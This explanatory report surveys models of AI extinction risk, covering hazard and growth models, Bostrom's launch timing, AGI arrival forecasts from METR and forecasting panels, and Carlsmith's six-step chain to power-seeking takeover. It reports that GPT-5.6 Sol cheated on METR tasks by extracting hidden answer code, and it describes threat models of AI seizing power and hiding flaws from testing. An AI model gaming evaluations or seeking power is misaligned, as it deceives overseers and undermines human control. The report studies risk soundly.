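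The simple model gives no reason to expect that the hazard will fall. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2022 that people had mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner respond by adding a government that can give up some consumption for safety:

Hazard = d × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and d, α and β are constants. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. With these values, doubling A doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. But if they keep consumption where it was and spend all the extra output on safety, x falls to one half, x² falls to one quarter, and the hazard halves.

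At first, the best policy in the model is to spend nothing on safety, so the hazard rises with technology. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being and they have a better future to lose, so they spend more on safety and the hazard eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in models of pollution. The hazard falls fast enough for lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly, which in the model means that a parameter, γ, is above 1. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard still falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

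Their simulation starts in 1949 and gives about a 65% chance of lasting survival from the present. The hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks at a little under 0.2% around mid-century. In the long run, it falls by about 0.4% a year, so it halves about every 170 years. A sudden ten-year jump forward in technology would raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner present the 65% as an illustration, not a forecast. They took growth of 2% a year and a γ of 1.5 from macroeconomic research, but chose the other inputs so that today's hazard would match a widely cited 0.1% from the economist Nicholas Stern (2007) and the peak would be easy to see on a graph. The hazard covers man-made threats in general, so the model has no separate probability for AI. The model also assumes that governments respond in the best possible way by their own preferences, though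 Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other researchers who think actual policy is far from this.

If the hazard rises with consumption and nobody acts to reduce it, the chance of survival instead falls towards zero. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so if consumption grows by a fixed percentage each year, the hazard rises by a constant amount. If the hazard started at zero and grew by 0.01 percentage points a year, the chance of survival would be 61% after a century and 14% after two. Another version caps the hazard, but the chance of survival still falls towards zero because the hazard never declines. The disagreement with Trammell and Aschenbrenner is about whether people will spend money on safety and whether that spending will reduce the hazard.

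Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider dangers that come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, doubling the speed of progress brings the same total risk sooner. The same is true of the arrival formula, where raising a from 2% to 4% a year increases the risk by 2100 from 7.7% to 9.5% but leaves the long-run risk at 10%. If developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, faster progress can raise the total risk. Someone who thinks competition makes AI companies careless would probably expect this. With a policy response, faster progress could raise or lower the total risk.

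In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models in which stopping progress is perfectly safe. They find that if risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. For AI, this argument depends on which dangers already exist. Halting AI research would prolong the threat from nuclear weapons, but superintelligence adds nothing to today's hazard because it has not been built.

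### How long to use a dangerous AI

The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger would be worth accepting for the growth that AI might bring. His model appears in the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has the same probability of ending humanity in each year of use. People can switch it off at any time and keep the higher living standards afterwards.

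Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth $250,000, about six times a year's consumption of $40,000. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, another year of AI brings 10% growth and an expected loss equivalent to 6% of consumption, so it is worth continuing. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and people should stop at once. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, so eventually they should stop using the AI even if the annual extinction risk is only 1%. When they should stop depends on how much they value further wealth. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow about 55-fold over that time, and humanity would face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much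 as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

In a survival-time model, the survival curve would fall by 1% a year while people used the AI and then level off, at 0.67 in one case and 0.96 in the other. The difference comes entirely from people's preferences, since the AI is equally dangerous in both cases. Jones derives how long people should use the AI but assumes how dangerous it is. He calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", and the 10% growth rate is a deliberately generous assumption.

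Jones's main conclusion is that people should be cautious about AI if extra wealth soon loses its value to them. This conclusion can change if AI also cures diseases, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Large medical gains can therefore make a much higher extinction risk acceptable.

The economist Tom Houlden extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* to include growth without AI and progress on safety during a pause. In August 2025 he announced that his code had contained an error. The corrected version favours pausing in some cases where the original did not. Coding errors like this can make a model's results wrong even when its assumptions are reasonable.

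### Waiting for a safer launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, focuses on medical gains. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would therefore raise the life expectancy of people alive today unless the chance of it killing everyone were above 97%.

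This is an average over individual lives, and it can rise while humanity's chance of survival falls. If the launch had a 95% chance of killing everyone, people's average remaining life would still rise from 40 years to 70, because they would live very long if humanity survived. Humanity's survival function would drop from 1 to 0.05 on the day of the launch.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people work on safety. If the risk today is p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, the risk at launch after t years is:

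q(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

Delaying the launch makes it safer, but some people die before they can benefit. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best launch date is then about nine years away, when the risk has fallen to 19%. At that point, waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the loss would also be about 2% of people. If the risk started below 19%, the best choice under the formula would be to launch immediately.

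The answer changes if the goal is humanity's survival. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and a successful launch would eliminate that risk. Waiting is then worthwhile until the launch risk falls to just under 1%, which takes about 38 years from the same 50% starting point. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases, but the wait is longer because humanity's yearly extinction risk is far smaller than an individual's yearly risk of death.

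In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for counting only people who are alive today. Haggstrom points out that many people care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of extinction for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks it would be wrong to launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom states that his analysis covers only existing people and does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom regards this as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. His criticism is mainly about what people should value, and it does not affect the formula for falling risk. But it shows why a modeller should not use Bostrom's launch dates as forecasts, since people with other values would choose later ones.

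The death rates in the paper come from population statistics, but p₀ and r are assumptions. Bostrom tries many combinations, including some he calls perhaps unrealistically extreme. He expects safety to improve rapidly once researchers have a system they can study directly, and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully. He adds that a badly run pause could make matters worse, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

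In another version, people do not know the initial risk but can learn about it from tests. Bostrom gives equal weight to seven possible values, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system with a 20% risk, for example, fails each test 20% of the time. One failed test would raise the average estimate from 50% to about 80%, and one pass would lower it to about 20%. This usefully shows how evidence could replace a guess, but it assumes that a system fails tests exactly as often as it would cause extinction. The results of a real test, such as one for whether an AI system deceives its developers, would have a much less certain connection to the probability of extinction.

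A survival-time model can use the falling risk without adopting Bostrom's views about when to launch. If AI arrives at a constant rate a, and the conditional risk falls from p₀ at rate r until it arrives, the probability that AI ever causes extinction is:

p₀ × a / (a + r)

If the extinction risk from AI's arrival starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, an arrival rate of 2% a year gives an eventual risk of about 1.6%. An arrival rate of 10% a year gives about 4.9%, because AI would probably arrive before safety work had achieved much. When the conditional risk depends on the arrival date, an estimate of that date affects both when the survival curve falls and the level at which it flattens.

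## When AI might surpass human ability

Researchers can study when AI will surpass human ability more easily than they can study the danger that follows. They can watch AI systems improve from month to month, and they will eventually learn whether a forecast for a given year was right. Even so, published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters define "surpassing human ability" differently.

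### What counts as arrival

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The corresponding dates for machines that could fully automate every occupation were 2037 and 2116. The two 50% dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks and machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job.

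The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more exact definition. An AI system counts as AGI if it is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel for the probability that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

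Metaculus, the forecasting website, defines general AI through specific tests. A "weakly general" AI has to do well at conversation, reasoning, school mathematics and an old video game. The full version of general AI has to pass harder tests, including assembling a complicated model car. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus's list of questions were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the full version.

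The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two thresholds. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the group published in November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress.

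| Threshold | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Every occupation fully automatable | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
| Better than people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work | Expert panel, 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Metaculus's full version of general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | Median October 2032 |
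| Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures, November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Different definitions don't fully explain the spread in forecast dates. AI Futures' threshold is at least as demanding as the panel's in most respects, yet its forecasts are decades earlier, so the two groups must also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

The panel's definition and AI Futures' Top-Expert-Dominating AI are the closest matches for a model of AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work. The danger could still start before the panel's date, because a company might use a very powerful system privately for months before selling it, or run one that costs more than the definition allows. People might recognize the system's ability even later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi distinguishes the dates when AI gains an ability, when people can no longer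 change course, and when everyone is dead, and forecasts of arrival cover only the first.

### What the measurements show

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon published by METR, the AI evaluation organisation. METR times skilled people on software tasks that take them from a few seconds to many hours. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this is useful because human working time puts easy and hard tests on one scale. Models soon master any single test, and their scores on a harder replacement can't be compared with their earlier ones.

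*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This 180-fold increase over 35 months is equivalent to doubling every 4.7 months. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024.

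The choice between those two rates changes the forecast by more than two years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is a little over seven doublings from 12 hours. At 89 days per doubling, AI would reach tasks of that length in late 2027. At 196 days, it would reach them in early 2030.

The 12-hour estimate is also rough. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and to find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The doubling time since GPT-4 would be 5.6 months if the true value were 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it were 66 hours.

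In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, and METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts that it was no longer a clear measure of ability. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

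A 50% success rate is a low standard for replacing a person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research company Epoch AI, combines scores on many tests, so it does not depend on one set of tasks. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 166. It scores 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The top score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. We cannot use this trend to predict when AI will surpass human ability, because no score on the index represents human ability.

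Time horizons have a similar problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, written for AI Futures in August, admit that they do not know which horizon would be long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. They prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that the extra speed, meaning the speedup factor minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates give this calculation:

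1. AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, so the extra speed is 1.
2. AI could replace the programmers entirely at about 20 times normal speed, when the extra speed is 19.
3. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings.
4. At five months per doubling, this takes 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028.

Changing the endpoint from a 20-fold to a 40-fold speedup moves the date by only about five months. The starting point, the current speedup, matters much more. Using Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. That figure is the bottom of the range in a METR study. METR thought the study's estimates were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Employees' own estimates may be too high.

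### The acceleration at Anthropic

A separate METR investigation, published on 5 November 2026, led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research, including unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

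Lifland and colleagues used METR's rough guess that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

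That is a large change to base mainly on one investigation of one company. Anthropic removed many details from the published report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The case for acceleration also depends on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. He finds the acceleration convincing, but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

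Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* challenges such early dates with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can easily mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

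Both findings could be correct, because METR compared test scores at Anthropic and Naam looked at daily work elsewhere. Employees may also give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures, which would be the most useful evidence for settling the disagreement. If AI improves quickly only on work that is easy to check, it could still speed up a lot of AI research, but it would take longer to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work.

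### How earlier forecasts turned out

A year earlier, the AI Futures Project had instead moved its dates later. Its scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were later. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the revised date for superintelligence as 2034. Progress was then faster than the new model had predicted.

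Most other forecasters also expected slower progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Some of the clearest comparisons are below. The programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

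| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming) | 14% (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

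The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet fully validated it, but Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

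Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and he sees none. He also found that leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic: what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. These errors therefore justify a bigger correction to forecasts about mathematics and programming than to forecasts about AI replacing people across the economy.

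One recent panel forecast still looks slow. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and at METR's slower doubling time of 196 days, it would reach eight hours by August 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but progress would have to slow a lot to match their 2030 date.

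Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people in general have not all moved in the same direction. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds by a date between 2040 and 2050. The AI researchers' date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the 2026 panel's median is again around mid-century. The Metaculus median changed far more, from about 50 years away in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The surveys and Metaculus use different definitions, so what people expect AI to do may have changed even where the date has not.

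### Turning a forecast into an arrival rate

A survival model with a one-time risk needs an arrival rate, and the institute's panel gives enough information to estimate one. The median expert put the chance of general AI before 2100 at 80%, and the median date, if it happens, was 2050. The probability of arrival by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%. With 24 years between 2026 and 2050, the constant arrival rate, a, is:

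a = −ln(1 − 0.40) / 24 = 0.0213, or about 2.1% a year

The panel's other answers provide a check on the assumption that the rate is constant:

| Year | Chance of arrival from the panel's answers | Chance at 2.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 24% |
| 2050 | 40% | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% | 56% |
| 2100 | 80% | 79% |

The fit is close, although the panel's answers imply a slightly lower rate before 2039 and a higher one from 2039 to 2065. The overall probability reaches 50% around 2058 rather than in 2050, because the experts gave a 20% chance that general AI will not arrive this century.

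Multiplying 80% by one half assumes that the two medians describe the same typical expert. They may not. Suppose three experts give these answers:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the median of the first column of percentages (80%) by the median of the second (50%) gives 40%, but the median of the experts' actual probabilities by 2050 is 30%. To avoid this error, a modeller would need each person's answers, or answers to a direct question about the probability by 2050.

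The institute defines the event as agreement by most of the panel, so 2.1% is the rate at which experts would recognise a qualifying system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers found an error in how it treated an earlier question about what panellists would agree on. The 2026 question is about the probability that a majority will agree, which is easier to use, but most experts might be late to notice a qualifying system or might disagree about whether it qualifies.

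The same conversion shows how much definitions matter. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the forecast for machines that outperform people at every task gives an arrival rate of about 0.029 a year, while the forecast for full automation of every occupation gives 0.0075. TechBullion's figures for Metaculus give roughly 0.10. AI Futures' range of 35% to 65% before 2028 requires a rate between 0.38 and 0.92. That last rate is unsuitable for projections over decades because it depends on the current acceleration. If AI has not surpassed top experts by 2030, the acceleration has probably stopped, and the rate would then be lower.

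The next year will provide some evidence about which rate is better. From November 2026 to the end of 2027, the panel's 2.1% a year gives a probability of arrival of about 2.4%, while the middle of AI Futures' range is 50%. If the definitions are close enough to compare, an arrival in that period would favour AI Futures' forecast by about 20 to 1, while no arrival would favour the panel's by only about 2 to 1. A deliberate slowdown would make the comparison unfair, because AI Futures assumes there won't be one. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

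An arrival date contains no information about the harm that would follow, but we can calculate how much changing the date would affect the extinction risk. If arrival by 2050 were certain instead of 40% likely, and the conditional risk of extinction stayed the same, the extinction risk by 2050 would be 2.5 times as high. For 2100, replacing the panel's rate with certain arrival would raise the risk by only about a quarter. Changing the conditional risk from 1% to 10% would multiply the extinction risk by ten at either date.

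## How likely extinction is once AI surpasses human ability

People who agree on when AI will surpass human ability can still put the risk of extinction once it does at 1% or at 50%. Because there are no past cases to count, some researchers break that risk into a chain of steps, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay did for an AI takeover. They estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiply the probabilities. It may be possible to find evidence about some of the steps, even though it isn't possible for the risk as a whole.

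### Six steps to losing control

The best-known chain comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first released in 2021 while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. This threshold is lower than surpassing human ability at nearly all cognitive work, because a system could meet it and still be worse than people at many things.

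In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six steps to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith reports their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The running totals below give the probability that every step so far happens by 2070:

| Step, given the steps before it | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
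|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
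| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He still gives step 3 only 40% because developers may just need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and because ordinary testing should expose many problems before release, unless the system hides them.

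Step 4 depends on people using risky systems despite the danger. He compares these systems to unusually clever chimpanzees that could rapidly design a vaccine but would, in some circumstances, seize power for themselves. During a pandemic, many people would want to use them, and those who refused would fall behind rivals who did not. But companies and governments have good reason to avoid mistakes that cause $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

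Small changes to each of Carlsmith's six estimates add up to a large change in the total. If every step were 10 percentage points less likely, the total would be 1.6%. If every step were 10 points more likely, with the last one capped at 100%, it would be 12.7%. His own low and high estimates gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six steps.

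He also gives two reasons to doubt the whole exercise. First, the story describes one very specific possible future, and he expects most stories of that kind to turn out wrong. Second, most of the people he discusses it with already worry about AI.

### The step where forecasts separate

Carlsmith and the superforecasters give similar odds that the first four steps will all happen, resulting in a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI. His estimate is 14%, and their answers imply 10%. The superforecasters expect the technology sooner than Carlsmith does and think it is harder to make safe, but they are more confident that people will prevent large failures.

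The estimates diverge at step 5, where he gives a 40% chance, and they give 5%, that people would fail to regain control after a disaster. Carlsmith thinks people might well succeed, because other AI systems could help with the defence and a system that is better than people in some fields is still not all-powerful. He still gives 40% because a world that had already let things go so far would probably have weak safeguards and careless competitors.

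A trillion-dollar disaster would therefore widen the gap between the two sides' estimates, since it would confirm a step they both accept without settling the one they dispute. Carlsmith's remaining probability of permanent disempowerment would rise to 40% and the superforecasters' to 5%, increasing the gap from about five percentage points to 35.

The superforecasters' answers are also not very consistent. Multiplying their medians gives 0.2%, but they gave 1% when Good Judgment asked for the overall probability directly. In answer to a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. They gave that arrival a 40% chance, which implies at least a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by 2200. The longer period explains part of the difference from 0.2%. Also, the product of the medians for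 separate steps need not equal the median of people's overall estimates, the same problem that affected the expert panel's arrival dates. A modeller who wanted "the superforecasters' estimate" would have to choose among figures that differ by a factor of about ten.

### Errors that multiplication can introduce

Forecasters can treat connected steps as if they were independent, as Nate Silver probably did with Trump's nomination. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has an 80% chance of going wrong if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. A forecaster who considers the three separately will give each a 45% chance and multiply them to get a 9% chance of catastrophe. But the first failure is evidence that control is hard, which raises the chance of the second to 72%. After two failures, the chance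 of the third is 79%, so the chance of catastrophe is 26%.

The framing of the chain can also raise or lower the total. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe, instead of what must go right for humanity to reach lasting safety, and compares this to a similar complaint from the AI researcher Nate Soares. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each of five conditions an 80% chance. The risk is 33% if all five are required for catastrophe, but 67% if all five are required for safety.

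Carlsmith anticipated some of this. He notes that his total is a lower bound for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out deliberate misuse of AI. He also tried a three-step version, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, since he already knew the answer from the six-step version. Using fewer steps can also mislead, because one broad question can hide several things that all have to happen.

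### Averaging uncertain steps

A different criticism leads to a lower figure. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates searched for models that gave a probability for each step towards an AI catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. Bates then asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a similar chain, assuming that advanced AI is invented and setting no end date. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% chance that AI escapes control and permanently disempowers humanity.

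Bates argues that this hides how uncertain each step is. The alternative method has four parts:

1. Pick one respondent's answer to each question at random.
2. Multiply these answers to get one possible total.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Look at the whole spread of totals.

About half of the totals were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or higher. Low answers have a large effect because the steps are multiplied together, so later steps can't raise the total. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a total of 1.3%.

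The headline figure of 1.6% summarises the spread as a geometric mean of odds, which means turning each probability into odds, averaging the logarithms of those odds and converting the result back to a probability. Readers of the essay objected that this is the wrong average for a bet. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, for example, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6%, but the ordinary average gives 10%.

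For a survival-time model, the critics are right, because S(t) has to reflect how often the event would happen across all the possibilities. The geometric mean is easier to justify when several people estimate the same probability and a few give extreme answers. Bates concedes that 1.6% may not be the fair odds for a bet and cares more about the spread. The spread is useful in practice because, if the risk is probably tiny but possibly enormous, it is very valuable to find out which.

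The spread is harder to trust because it reflects disagreement among 42 people, not measured variation in the world. Picking each answer from a different person also separates opinions that tend to go together, since someone who thinks AI is hard to make safe probably also thinks it is hard to contain. When respondents estimated the overall probability directly, their average was 23.2%, higher than the average calculated by multiplying the separate answers.

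The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert differed substantially from everyone else only on whether an out-of-control AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone. They gave this outcome an average probability of 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group. This result fits the comparison with the superforecasters. Bates also found that, among the questions about losing control, the disempowerment question best separated low estimates of total risk from high ones.

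### A shorter chain with a delayed danger

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use only four probabilities in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The first, p₁, is the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within a chosen period. The second, p₂, is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, with people no longer able to interfere. The third, p₃, is the chance that its goals conflict with human well-being. If they do not, p₄ is the chance that it cannot correct its goals when circumstances change. Then:

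p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

"Doom" here means extinction or permanent disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner work out nine scenarios, five of which appear below. Dividing each total by p₁ gives the last column, the risk once such AI exists:

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Total | Risk if the AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% | 100% |
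| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | 1.9% |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

These totals are not new evidence, because Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the four probabilities and chose values that reproduce totals already quoted by well-known people and groups. Their table is still useful because it shows that the risk after the AI arrives can't be worked out from the total alone. The second and third scenarios have almost the same total, about 20%, but the risk after arrival is nearly twice as high in the third.

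The two economists disagree with Carlsmith about how readily people would lose control. They expect competition to force companies and governments to hand over decisions, because human judgement would slow them down, and they expect a takeover to be irreversible. They also assume that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover, and they acknowledge that this leaves out misuse.

Their p₄ changes the shape of the survival curve. An AI might begin with good goals and do lethal harm much later, for instance through a pollutant whose effects nobody understood at first. The danger would then continue long after the transition, so the curve would keep falling instead of levelling off.

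### Why disempowerment does not settle extinction

Neither chain ends in extinction. Carlsmith's sixth step is the probability that a permanent loss of power would destroy most of the value of humanity's future. He regards this as largely a philosophical question, which may explain why the superforecasters gave the step only 40%. A model of extinction needs a different final step, the probability that everyone dies after humanity loses power.

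Nobody in these sources has estimated the probability that disempowerment would end in extinction. Dividing Carlsmith's 5.4% for disempowerment by his 65% for step 1 gives an 8.3% risk of disempowerment if the systems he describes arrive by 2070. The conditional risk of extinction would be 0.8% if a tenth of such cases ended with everyone dead, 4.2% if half did, and 7.5% if nine-tenths did, a ninefold range.

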